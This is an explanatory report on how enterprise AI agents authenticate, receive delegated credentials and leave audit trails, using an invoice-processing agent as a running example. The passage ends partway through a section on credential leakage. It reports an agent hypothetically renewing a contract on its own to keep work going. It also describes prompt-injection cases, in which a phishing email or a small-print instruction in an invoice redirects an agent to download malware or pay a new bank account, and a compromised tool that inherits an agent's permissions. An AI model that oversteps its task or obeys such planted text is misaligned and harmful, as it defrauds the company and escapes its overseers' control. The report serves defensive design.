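# Securing the credentials, secrets and audit logs of enterprise AI agents

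## Agents, credentials and logs in an enterprise automation platform

An enterprise automation platform is software that carries out business tasks across a company's other systems, for instance by reading an order in one system and updating the stock record in another. The platform needs a credential (a password, key, certificate or token) for each system to show who is asking or what the holder may do. The company limits what each credential permits and logs its use. Many platforms now also run AI agents, which use a language model to choose steps toward a goal and carry them out with tools. Companies have to provide credentials, limits and logs for these agents too.

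### From fixed workflows to agents

Business automation is much older than language models. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, trace it from workflow management systems, which tracked pieces of work and kept digital records of them, to business process management suites, in which an analyst diagrams the process and an engine routes work between people and systems. Robotic process automation developed in parallel, using software bots that operate other programs through their screens, as a clerk would. In one of the paper's examples, a bot extracts the data from an emailed invoice and enters it in another system through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

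In all of these, a person fixes the steps beforehand. Engines such as Camunda compile the workflow diagram and run it, so every run must follow the diagram's structure, as *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) notes. If the diagram puts an approval before a payment, no run reaches the payment without passing the approval. Runs typically start from an event or a schedule and continue unattended, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). Companies can tolerate unattended runs because a reviewer can read the workflow's definition in advance and see which systems it will use and what it will do there. The company can then limit the workflow's credential to those systems and actions.

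With an agent, the definition no longer contains the path. Familusi, Manning and colleagues, in *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents*, a paper from the software vendors Docker, Keycard and Snyk, describe an agent as "programmed at runtime" by the content it processes. That content includes the user's instructions, but also retrieved documents and the results that tools return. Munalingal, in *AI Agents Don’t Earn Trust, They Inherit It*, draws the consequence for auditing: a reviewer could audit a workflow by reading its definition, whereas an agent's path emerges only as it runs. (Munalingal works for Itential, which sells an automation platform with agents on it.)

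OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares three ways of handling the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and vendor record, and decides whether anything odd needs a second opinion. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, and can continue when information is missing. Suppose a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would escalate the renewal and conventional software would stop, but an agent might try to renew the subscription so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the vendor and amount are within the agent's limits, the renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent the task of signing one.

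Few companies seem to hand a whole process over to an agent so far. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, report on a trial of ten agent platforms at the innovation laboratory of a global bank. Most of the enterprise deployments they observed were workflows with agentic steps, in which the order of steps is fixed and a model carries out some of them, such as drafting a reply to a customer's email. These observations come from one bank, but the distinction matters for security anywhere, because a model that only drafts text inside a fixed step needs no credential for the step that follows. Ali and colleagues recommend the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome.

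### The path of a request

A company might use an agent to process its supplier invoices. This invoice agent reads the accounts mailbox, checks each invoice against the purchase orders, submits payment requests to the finance system and emails suppliers about mismatches.

A task begins when an invoice arrives or a clerk asks the agent to clear the morning's backlog. The request goes to the agent runtime, the software and environment in which the agent runs. The runtime combines the company's standing instructions, the request and a description of each available tool into a text for the model. The model, which often runs on another company's servers, sends text back. This is sometimes a finished answer, but in the middle of a task it is more often a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the values to fill in, such as "look up purchase order 4471".

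The model cannot contact the purchase-order system directly. The runtime reads the tool call and hands it to a tool connector, a program that turns it into a request the target system understands. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and use outside tools and data. The connector attaches a credential and sends the request. The target system checks the credential, decides whether to allow the operation, performs it if allowed, and returns a result, which the runtime adds to the text before it calls the model again. Processing one invoice can easily require a dozen of these requests. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that the agent may fetch tools and data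 for the model many times before it responds.

Credentials, permission checks and logs turn up at several points on the way. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Component | Credentials there | Permission check | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A password or signed-in session | May this person run this agent? | Sign-ins |
| Agent runtime | Often keys for the tools, in settings or files | May this agent call this tool? | Prompts, tool calls and results |
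| Model | None needed, but it receives any secret that enters its text | None that a company can rely on | The model provider's usage records |
| Tool connector | The credential for the target system, in its own storage or fresh from a separate store | Is this particular call within limits? | Requests it forwards |
| Target system | Its own list of accounts and permissions | May this account perform this operation? | What changed, and under which account |

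The target system makes the final decision on whether to carry out an operation. It receives a credential and the requested operation, but usually not the email that started the task or the model's explanation for the call. The runtime has both the email and the explanation, but cannot always tell what the target system finally did. Familusi and colleagues point out that an agent's work therefore leaves fragments of a record in many places, and that some may have expired or lost their link to the task by the time the work finishes.

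### Identity, permission and record

A principal is a person, organization or program that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request. For example, the invoice agent is authenticated when the finance system verifies that the token presented by the connector belongs to that agent, though how much a token proves depends on its format. Authorization then determines whether the principal may do what it requested. The finance system may let the invoice agent submit a payment request for €4,000 but reject the agent's attempt to approve it with the same valid token.

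Companies with thousands of employees usually grant permissions by role rather than person by person. Under role-based access control, a company attaches permitted actions to roles, as NIST's glossary entry *role-based access control (RBAC)* defines it, and then assigns the roles to people. The invoice company might have a clerk role that can submit payment requests and a manager role that can approve them. It could assign the clerk role to six employees and to the agent. Some platforms already work this way. Itential's *Trust Center*, for example, describes the same role-based controls for human operators and agents.

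An agent needs an account to hold a role. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, such as an account named "invoice-agent" in the finance system. This becomes a problem when several people share the agent that uses the account. Familusi and colleagues imagine two employees, Alice and Bob, who both send jobs to a coding service that uses a single service account. When a request reaches the company's internal system, nothing in it shows who sent it, and text from Alice's files can lead the service to use authority meant for Bob.

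Many agents impersonate employees. They work under an employee's account, using the employee's password, token or open session, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry standards body for online identity, told NIST that people sharing their credentials with agents is the most pressing security threat to agent systems today. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, also describes the practice as common. Both judgements draw on practitioners' reports.

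Some credentials are secrets, meaning they are safe only while they stay undisclosed. A secrets manager is a service that stores secrets and releases them only to programs with permission. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one called AWS Secrets Manager. AWS's identity service for agents stores API keys in Secrets Manager and users' access tokens in a token vault.

An audit log is a record the company keeps of who did what, when and under what authority, so that it can review those actions later. One entry might show that at 09:14 the invoice agent, acting for a clerk named Ruiz, submitted request 2208 to pay a particular supplier €4,000.

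Prompt injection, the one term here specific to language models, is text in a message, document or tool result that a model treats as an instruction though its author has no authority to give one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, call an injection indirect when the attacker plants the text in material that the agent will retrieve, and direct when the attacker controls part of the user's own input. An agent that reads mail from strangers is constantly exposed to indirect injection.

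Authentication and roles do not stop an agent from following a malicious instruction in a document it reads. If an invoice includes an instruction in small print to use a new bank account, and the invoice agent follows it, the agent's token is still valid, its role still permits payment requests, and the log accurately records that it submitted the request.

### Who runs the agent and who protects its credentials

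The same request path can run through one company or several. When the enterprise runs the agent, it controls the servers or cloud account where the runtime sits, and it protects the credentials. The model provider processes all the text that the runtime sends, including the invoices and any password put there by mistake, and returns the model's output.

When a provider runs the agent, much of this work moves to the provider. According to OpenAI, a platform that stores or brokers credentials has to protect them and enforce the access it provides. The enterprise still has to decide who may invoke the agent and which data and applications it may reach. AWS divides responsibility similarly for AgentCore, its hosted agent service. AWS protects the infrastructure, and the customer's responsibilities depend on which services it uses and how sensitive its data is. Even if the provider protects a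 credential perfectly, the customer may have given that credential far too much access.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes one such arrangement, in which the customer stores a credential in a vault on Anthropic's platform, and the platform injects the token when the agent connects to the tool server whose address matches the entry. Programs often read secrets from environment variables, which are named settings available to them as they run. For these secrets, the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent works) holds only a placeholder. Anthropic can also refresh an access token when it expires, which implies that the company holds whatever it needs to obtain new ones.

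Responsibility for credentials can also be split between the provider and the customer. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* describes an option that lets customers of Anthropic's hosted agents run the tools inside their own infrastructure. OpenAI notes that customers remain responsible for the connectors they operate, even when an agent elsewhere starts the request. Itential says its automation platform leaves credentials in gateways or vaults that the customer controls and injects them only at run time. The invoice agent might well end up with its mailbox token in a provider's vault and its finance key in the company's own gateway, so anyone who needed to shut it out quickly would have to act in both places.

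### The invoice agent's four connections

For any deployment, OpenAI suggests asking what the agent can reach and what harm is still possible with the controls in place. It calls this remaining harm the blast radius. The invoice agent has four connections, and the possible harm varies a good deal between them.

- The accounts mailbox, with permission to read. It holds contracts and bank details, and perhaps the odd password-reset link, all of which a manipulated agent could collect. It is also the way in for attackers, since anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model.
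- The purchase-order system, with permission to look up orders. Prices and supplier terms could leak. If the company grants permission to edit as well, to save itself trouble later, a changed order could make a false invoice match.
- The finance system, with permission to submit payment requests. Money could go to the wrong account, or twice to the right one. If a person approves every request, the worst the agent can complete alone is a bad request in a queue; if the system pays small sums automatically, it is a payment.
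- Outgoing email to suppliers. The agent could send confidential documents to an outsider or agree to a price increase, and it would do so from a genuine company address.

The connections are more dangerous in combination than separately. Familusi and colleagues use "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that takes in untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside. If any one of these is removed, an injected instruction can no longer make the agent send sensitive data out. The invoice agent's two email connections alone give it all three, and its job requires both connections. Requiring approval for each outgoing message would help, but, as OpenAI says of a similar customer-service agent, it does not undo the agent's access to sensitive records it has already read or close other routes by which they might leave.

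The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical scenario involving a similar agent. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's permissions, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program has more authority than the person steering it.

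Every control that failed in that scenario is of a familiar type, and the organization could have made each one stricter. Whether stricter controls would be enough is disputed. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to a US government inquiry that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. An organization's trust model consists of its assumptions about which principals and components it may rely on, and the controls that enforce those assumptions. The dispute is over whether agents can inherit the existing model, with the access controls, secret storage and audit logs that now govern employees and programs, or whether software that chooses its own steps needs a separate one.

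## How an agent proves who it is and on whose behalf it acts

When Ruiz, the clerk, asks the invoice agent to clear the morning's backlog, each payment request involves two principals: the agent that submits it and Ruiz, for whom the agent acts. The finance system needs both names because it may allow Ruiz to do things that it would refuse to software working for Ruiz, and because an auditor may later want to know whether a clerk or a program entered a supplier's new bank account. Many common ways of logging in an agent supply only one name, and some supply neither.

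### From borrowed logins to workload identities

The weakest arrangement is a borrowed login, where the agent uses Ruiz's password or open session and its actions appear in the finance system as Ruiz's. Anyone who steals the password can do whatever Ruiz can do. With single sign-on, where one login opens many applications, that access can extend well beyond finance. The company also can't shut the agent out without locking out Ruiz.

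An API key is a long string that a service issues to a customer and accepts with each request. It is a bearer token, so it works for whoever presents it. The finance system can use the key to identify which customer account is calling, but not which program holding a copy of the key sent the request. A thief can do whatever the key permits at that one service, often until somebody replaces the key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an antipattern for agents because they convey no identity, are typically long-lived and are hard to replace.

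*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) points out that the person who creates an agent typically lacks the authority to set up credentials in the systems it will use. Companies therefore end up with a single credential for all the agents in an installation, and the receiving systems can't attribute an action to a particular agent.

A service account is better if only one agent uses it. Requests to the finance system then identify the agent as "invoice-agent", and the company can disable that account without disrupting anyone else. The requests still don't identify Ruiz as the person the agent is acting for. If the account has a long-lived password or key, anyone who steals it gets all of the agent's permissions in that system, for every clerk the agent serves.

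An OAuth client is a program registered with a server that issues tokens. To use another system, such as a finance system, the client presents a token instead of a password. The token can identify the user as well as the program, and it can limit what the program may do. Someone who steals the token gets only those permissions until it expires, which may be in a few minutes. The client also has a long-lived secret that a thief could use to request more tokens, so security depends on how well that secret is stored.

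With a workload identity, an agent doesn't need a stored secret. The infrastructure that starts the agent checks what it has started and issues a short-lived credential, often tied to a cryptographic key that never leaves the machine. The receiving system can then tell which running program is calling. Someone who steals the credential has little time to use it, and may not be able to use it at all without the key. But a workload identity identifies only the program, so Ruiz's identity has to come from another source, which in most current designs is OAuth.

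### OAuth 2.0

OAuth 2.0 is a framework for giving a program limited access to a person's data or account without sharing their password. It involves four parties. Ruiz is the resource owner, the invoice agent is the client, and the finance system is the resource server. The fourth party, the authorization server, signs Ruiz in, asks for approval where the company requires it, and issues the tokens. In many companies, the authorization server is part of the identity provider, the service employees use to log in to everything else.

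The usual flow, for a task that Ruiz starts in person, goes like this:

1. The agent's software sends Ruiz's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's client ID and the scopes it wants, such as "payments.submit".
2. Ruiz signs in there and approves the request. The agent never receives the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a one-time code.
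4. The agent's software sends the code straight to the authorization server and proves that it is the registered client.
5. The authorization server returns an access token, and sometimes a refresh token, which the client can later trade for new access tokens.
6. The agent's software attaches the access token to its requests to the finance system.

The code in the third step passes through the browser, where an attacker might intercept it. A technique called PKCE makes a stolen code useless. The client generates a random value at the start and sends only a hash of it, a scrambled form that can't practically be reversed. To redeem the code, the client must supply the value itself, which an attacker who has only the code can't do.

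This flow requires Ruiz to be present, so it doesn't work when an invoice arrives at three in the morning and starts the agent automatically. For that case, OAuth has the client credentials grant, in which the agent authenticates as itself and gets a token that names no user. The alternative is to keep Ruiz's refresh token and use it overnight. This is convenient, but it leaves a record of Ruiz submitting payments that the agent submitted on its own.

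### One token exchange, with and without the agent's name

The flow above gives the agent a token for one system. Often, though, Ruiz has already signed in somewhere else, such as an accounts portal that passes the job and a token to the agent. The agent then needs a different token for the finance system, preferably without showing Ruiz another approval screen. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how to request one. It has been a published internet standard since January 2020 and covers both delegation and impersonation.

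Tokens in this setting are commonly JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a short piece of structured text, digitally signed by the issuer. Its named fields are called claims, and the "sub" (subject) claim identifies whom the token is about. The finance system can check the signature with the authorization server's public key, and the check fails if someone has altered a claim.

To submit request 2208, the agent sends roughly the following to the authorization server, leaving aside the fields that state each token's type:

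```
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token = Ruiz's token
actor_token   = the invoice agent's own token
audience      = https://finance.example
scope         = payments.submit
```

The authorization server verifies both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ruiz. It can base that decision on its own policy or on a "may_act" claim in Ruiz's token that names the agent in advance. If it approves, it issues a new token. The table shows the claims before the exchange and the two possible results, with expiry given as a clock time for readability.

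| Claim | Ruiz's token before | After, with delegation | After, with impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | https://login.example | https://login.example | https://login.example |
| sub (subject) | ruiz | ruiz | ruiz |
| act (actor) | absent | {"sub": "invoice-agent"} | absent |
| aud (audience) | https://agents.example | https://finance.example | https://finance.example |
| scope | payments.submit orders.read | payments.submit | payments.submit |
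| exp (expiry) | 10:00 | 09:19 | 09:19 |

The two results differ in a single claim. With delegation, the finance system can apply a rule such as "agents may submit payments of up to €5,000 for clerks", because the token shows that an agent is calling. With impersonation, the system treats the request as Ruiz's. The impersonation token is still much safer than Ruiz's password, since it can only be used to submit payments, at one system, for five minutes. But if the agent pays the wrong supplier, the finance system will record the payment as Ruiz's.

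The "act" claim helps only if the finance system reads it. Software written before agents were common may process only the "sub" claim, which names Ruiz. A delegation token then has the same effect as an impersonation token. A company that wants both names in its records has to check the receiving systems as well as the authorization server.

The agent's name might also appear in the "client_id" claim, which access tokens in JWT form usually include to name the OAuth client. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent there and the user in "sub", and require the receiving system to use both. That works when every agent is a separate client. On a platform that runs hundreds of agents as one client, "client_id" would name only the platform. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) warn in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that the identity of the client is not a substitute for the identity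 of the actor. Parecki and Campbell also co-wrote the Kasselman draft, so the two documents probably address different settings rather than disagree. At the invoice company, "client_id" can identify the agent only if the agent has its own client ID.

### Audience, expiry and proof of possession

A valid signature shows who issued a token, but not whether the right party is presenting it or whether it was sent to the right system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that attackers who obtain a token can make requests that look legitimate to the receiving system. Three further checks reduce what attackers can do with the token.

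Audience restriction limits where a token works. Suppose an attacker controls the purchase-order system's connector, which receives tokens from the agent. If the finance system accepted any valid token from the company's authorization server, the attacker could replay those tokens there and perhaps submit payments. The replay fails if the finance system accepts only tokens that name it in the "aud" claim. The receiving server has to check this claim because the token itself can't enforce it.

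Expiry limits how long a stolen token works. A token that lasts five minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in last week's log file, but malware running on the agent's machine can still take each new token as it arrives. Short lifetimes also mean that the agent must request tokens more often, so the authorization server must be available whenever the agent is working.

In a service made up of many small programs, one request may pass through several of them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that such a service swap the access token for a transaction token when the request arrives. A transaction token is short-lived and tied to one transaction and its details, such as the amount, so someone who finds it in a crash report can't use it to pay a different sum. The specification for transaction tokens is still a draft.

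Proof of possession changes the bearer rule by making a token usable only with a private key. One method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The agent's software generates a private and a public key, then uses the private key to sign a small proof for each request, containing the request's HTTP method and address. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's "cnf" claim. The finance system verifies the proof's signature, computes the fingerprint of the key that made it, and checks that it matches the one in the token. An attacker who copies the token from a log cannot sign a valid proof without the private key.

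The danger with DPoP is that one party may leave it out without telling the others. Parecki and colleagues address this in their protocol, in which a client asks an identity provider for a grant to present to another server. The provider's reply doesn't explicitly indicate whether the grant is tied to the client's key, so they advise the client to check the grant for a "cnf" claim and compare the fingerprint there with that of its own key. If the claim is present, the server receiving the grant must refuse it when it comes without a DPoP proof.

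Mutual TLS does a similar job one layer down. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and ordinarily only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and the authorization server can tie tokens to that certificate. Its weakness is that many companies place proxies or gateways in front of their systems, and these often end one encrypted connection and start another, so the finance system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. Signatures on individual requests pass through the gateway intact, but Kasselman and colleagues caution that an attacker may replay a signed message unless the receiver also checks its age, audience and unique identifier.

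None of these checks stops the invoice agent from following an instruction hidden in an invoice. Proof of possession protects against credential theft, but an attacker using prompt injection doesn't need to steal the credential, because the runtime would sign the proof for the resulting request with the correct key.

### SPIFFE, WIMSE and the AIMS draft

DPoP and mutual TLS both assume that the agent has a private key and that somebody can tell whose key it is. A company with three agents could register the keys by hand, but one that starts and stops thousands of agent processes a day needs to automate registration.

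SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of standards for identifying software, and companies already use it widely for ordinary programs. It gives each program, or workload, an identifier that looks like a web address, such as spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent. Here, company.example is the trust domain, which covers the workloads whose identities one authority vouches for. The identifier is carried in a credential called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, is generalising the same idea so that workloads can identify themselves across different systems. A SPIFFE identifier counts as a WIMSE identifier.

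Kasselman and colleagues start from the position that an agent is a workload and can therefore use all of this. They call the complete set of functions an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a conceptual model that a company could build from several products. Its layers run from identifiers and credentials up through provisioning, authentication and authorization to monitoring, and each layer relies on the ones below it. They propose no new protocol. For the invoice agent, the combination with OAuth would work roughly as follows:

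1. The company's servers start the agent. A provisioning component gathers evidence about it, for instance which software image is running and on which machine.
2. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the component issues an SVID for spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent, together with a fresh key.
3. The agent's software uses this credential to authenticate to the authorization server, in the place where an older OAuth client would have sent a stored secret.
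4. The authorization server issues an access token, either for the agent itself or, with Ruiz's approval or through a token exchange, for the agent acting for Ruiz.
5. The component renews the credential before it expires, and can look at the evidence again each time.

The credential's format affects how useful a stolen copy is. SPIFFE's certificate, the X.509-SVID, works with mutual TLS, so using it requires the private key. Its JWT-SVID is a bearer credential, which anyone who holds it can use until it expires. WIMSE's Workload Identity Token contains a public key, and the agent signs a separate proof with the matching private key. A company that says its agents have workload identities may therefore have strong protection against theft or only a short expiry time.

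In AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials or those for its tools, since an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model disclose them. The identity therefore belongs to the running software around the model, and the evidence in the first step also concerns that software. An agent that has just read a malicious invoice will still pass the check if its software image on disk is unchanged.

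Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their draft. They use the word "mission" for the task a user gives an agent, usually in ordinary language. Before the agent can ask for tokens, a person or a program has to turn "clear the backlog" into a list of systems and scopes, and the draft doesn't cover that step. Existing standards can carry the resulting list. Translating Ruiz's sentence into the right scopes is a much newer problem, and it is where an agent is most likely to ask for too much access.

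Kasselman and colleagues are stricter about approval. If the agent shows Ruiz a box that reads "Submit this payment?" and Ruiz clicks yes, the click alone authorizes nothing under AIMS, because a faulty agent could display the wrong amount or report a click that never happened. After the confirmation, the agent has to send a request to the authorization server, which can prompt Ruiz directly, for example with a phone notification. They suggest a protocol called CIBA for this, but acknowledge that it fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task.

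Kasselman and colleagues, who work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, released the last individual version of AIMS, number 03, on 6 July 2026. By 9 September the WIMSE working group had adopted the draft, which continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, but AIMS isn't yet a standard. Neither are several of the pieces it depends on, including the WIMSE credential formats and the rules for using SPIFFE credentials with OAuth.

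### Agents on somebody else's platform

AIMS is easiest to picture when the company runs its own agents. If the agents run on a provider's platform, the company's provisioning component can't inspect them, and the finance system's vendor has no reason to recognise the provider's internal identifiers. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes the Workload Authorization Grant for this case.

An administrator at the invoice company would configure the finance system's authorization server once to accept JWTs from one issuer, which the platform operates for this customer alone. The administrator would also map properties of agents to permissions, such as letting agents in the group "accounts" submit payments. After that, the platform signs a short-lived JWT whenever an agent needs access, and the agent exchanges it for an ordinary access token. Nobody registers the individual agents, so the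 authorization server has no record of an agent until the agent presents its first JWT.

In Carleton's example, the grant for a support agent lasts five minutes. Its "sub" claim holds an opaque identifier that the platform may never reassign to another agent. A separate claim holds the readable name, "Support Triage Agent", which people may change and systems must not use to decide on access. The grant also lists the agent's groups, its roles and the chat channel it works in. The receiving system's log could therefore attribute each action to one agent, which is impossible with a shared key.

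Because the authorization server accepts agents it has never seen before, it relies entirely on the platform's signature. An attacker who gained control of the signing key could presumably create fake agents with whatever properties the mapping requires for access. Carleton lists the platform's position as root of trust among the security considerations still to be written. The grant is also a bearer credential for now. It covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it could be used for the three-in-the-morning invoice but would not put Ruiz's name in the token.

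This is the least mature of the proposals here. Version 00 appeared in August 2026 as an individual exploratory draft with many sections still blank, and Carleton says it does not describe a shipped design or a position held by Anthropic.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Most of the invoice company's connectors probably follow MCP, so much of what happens in practice depends on its rules. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026. Authorization is optional. A tool server that runs on the same machine as the agent and exchanges text with it directly should take its credentials from the environment instead of following these rules. For servers reached over the web, the rules adopt OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates OAuth 2.0 and its later security advice.

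Under these rules the connector is the resource server and the agent runtime is the client. When the runtime first calls the purchase-order connector, it has no token. The connector rejects the call and returns the location of a description of the connector, including which authorization server it relies on and, ideally, which scopes the call needs. The runtime then identifies itself to that authorization server. Preferably, its client ID is the web address of a document describing it, so the two sides need no earlier arrangement. The flow then continues as it did for Ruiz above, with PKCE required. The runtime must also name the connector as the intended audience in each request for a token.

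The connector must check that the token names it as the intended recipient, and it must not pass that token on. To call the purchase-order system behind it, the connector needs a separate token for that system. These rules prevent the replay attack described earlier, but they also mean that Ruiz's identity isn't passed on automatically. Unless the connector does a token exchange, the purchase-order system may receive only the identity of the connector's own account.

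An agent's runtime may connect to dozens of servers that use different authorization servers. An attacker who controls one of these authorization servers can try to trick the runtime into sending it a code that an honest server issued, which is known as a mix-up attack. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this kind of attack as more prevalent where one client talks to many servers. A recently added rule requires the runtime to record which issuer it expects and compare that with the issuer named in the reply. However, authorization servers don't have to name themselves in the reply yet. If a server doesn't, and hasn't advertised that it will, the runtime proceeds without the check.

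The tokens are still bearer tokens. The protocol's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), updated on 16 November, lists finishing a DPoP specification, workload identities and token exchange as future work. It says that the present design assumes a person with a browser, and that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The next release of the specification is due on 30 March 2027. An agent that works overnight can already get a token in its own name, because the authorization rules let clients use the client credentials grant, but MCP still has no finished standard for accepting a workload identity from it.

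Companies have a different complaint about the browser flow, which is that it happens too often. Each employee has to approve each connection, and the security team has no single place to see or stop them. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* is an extension that moves the decision to the company's identity provider. It uses the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, that Parecki and colleagues are drafting:

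1. Ruiz signs in to the agent application through the identity provider, and the application receives a token that confirms who Ruiz is.
2. The application asks the identity provider to exchange that token for an ID-JAG addressed to the purchase-order connector's authorization server. The identity provider consults the company's policy and either issues one or refuses.
3. The application presents the ID-JAG to the connector's authorization server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token.

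No approval screen appears at the connector, but the connector's vendor still decides what to grant. Atlassian, which has this feature in private beta, validates the identity provider's statement and then issues its own scoped tokens.

The arrangement identifies Ruiz and the application, but not reliably the agent. A client may include a token for the actor when it requests an ID-JAG, but Parecki and colleagues leave it to later extensions to define what the identity provider should do with that token and whether an "act" claim should result. For now, the mechanism that companies are adopting to manage agents' access centrally can therefore produce tokens that don't distinguish between five agents inside one application.

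Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* on 18 June that the extension was stable, and named Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters. The grant it relies on is less settled, because it is still an Internet-Draft and its text can change after companies have built on it. The IETF's OAuth working group adopted the draft in September 2025, according to the draft history of Parecki and colleagues, and version 04, dated 21 May 2026, had an expiry date of 22 November. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone posts a new version, so the date is weak evidence about the draft's prospects.

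### When one agent calls another

Suppose the invoice agent asks a supplier-check agent to check bank details, and the second agent looks them up in the purchase-order system. There are now three principals, and the token the second agent presents determines which of them the purchase-order system can identify.

If the supplier-check agent uses a service account, the purchase-order system sees only that agent, and both Ruiz and the invoice agent disappear. If it gets an impersonation token, the system sees only Ruiz. If the invoice agent simply forwards its own token, a system that checks audiences should refuse it, and one that doesn't will record the invoice agent as having done what the supplier-check agent did. A second token exchange can preserve all three names, by placing one "act" claim inside another:

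```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "ruiz",
  "aud": "https://orders.example",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-check-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" names the party now acting, and the inner one names the party that acted before it. So the supplier-check agent is making this request for Ruiz, and the invoice agent gave it the task.

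A valid signature proves that the authorization server issued this token and put these names in it, and that neither agent could have written the claims itself. Under RFC 8693, the purchase-order system may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the standard does not allow the system to use the inner claim to enforce a rule such as "refuse anything that came through the invoice agent".

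Neither agent signs the token, so its history is the authorization server's account, assembled from the tokens that clients submitted. Parecki and colleagues note that in their own protocol, a client could combine a valid token for a user with an unrelated or less trusted token for an actor, and so obtain a grant that overstates the actor's authority. An authorization server can prevent this by checking that the user, the actor and the client belong together. RFC 8693 offers the "may_act" claim for this check but leaves much of the decision to local policy.

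The chain may also be incomplete or misleading without any attack. If an agent switches to a service account halfway through, the chain has no entry for the earlier steps. An agent that exchanges a token twice, first to narrow the scope and then to change the audience, may appear twice, so there may be fewer agents than entries. When the chain crosses into another company, the authorization server there issues its own token and may drop the earlier names, sometimes for good privacy reasons.

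Two drafts aim to improve these chains. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the path from one exchange to the next. They propose six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether they only declare it or let a recipient verify it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the more basic problem that OAuth's token types have no consistent way to represent an actor. The McGuinness draft is an individual proposal from April whose expiry date was 1 November, and the Prasad draft, from June, expires on 17 December. A company that needs verifiable chains today would have to build them itself or buy them from a single vendor.

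Even a chain with a signature at every step would record only which principals took part. Suppose the supplier-check agent reads a supplier's note saying that the bank details have changed, and reports the new account as confirmed. The supplier's note decided the outcome, but the supplier has no credential in the company's systems and is not in the token. Ruiz is in the token but did not approve anything about that account.

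## How credentials leak from agents and the platforms that store them

Many agents still depend on API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which are secure only if nobody else gets a copy. Agents make these credentials easy to copy because so much of what passes through an agent is stored as text in chats, logs, notes and scripts. Credentials can also leak from the platform behind the agent, which may hold the keys of hundreds of companies.

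### A key pasted into the chat

Suppose the invoice agent reports that it can't log in to the purchase-order system. Ruiz finds an API key for that system in an old setup email, pastes it into the chat and tells the agent to try again. The login works, and the agent clears the backlog.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how credentials can leak through a chain of five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. The researchers work at Corvic AI, which sells a credential vault they test in the paper, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but the chain doesn't depend on their product.

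Introduction is when a reusable secret enters something the agent handles, in this case through Ruiz's message. A developer could also introduce one by writing a key into a prompt template, a tool definition or an MCP server's configuration file.

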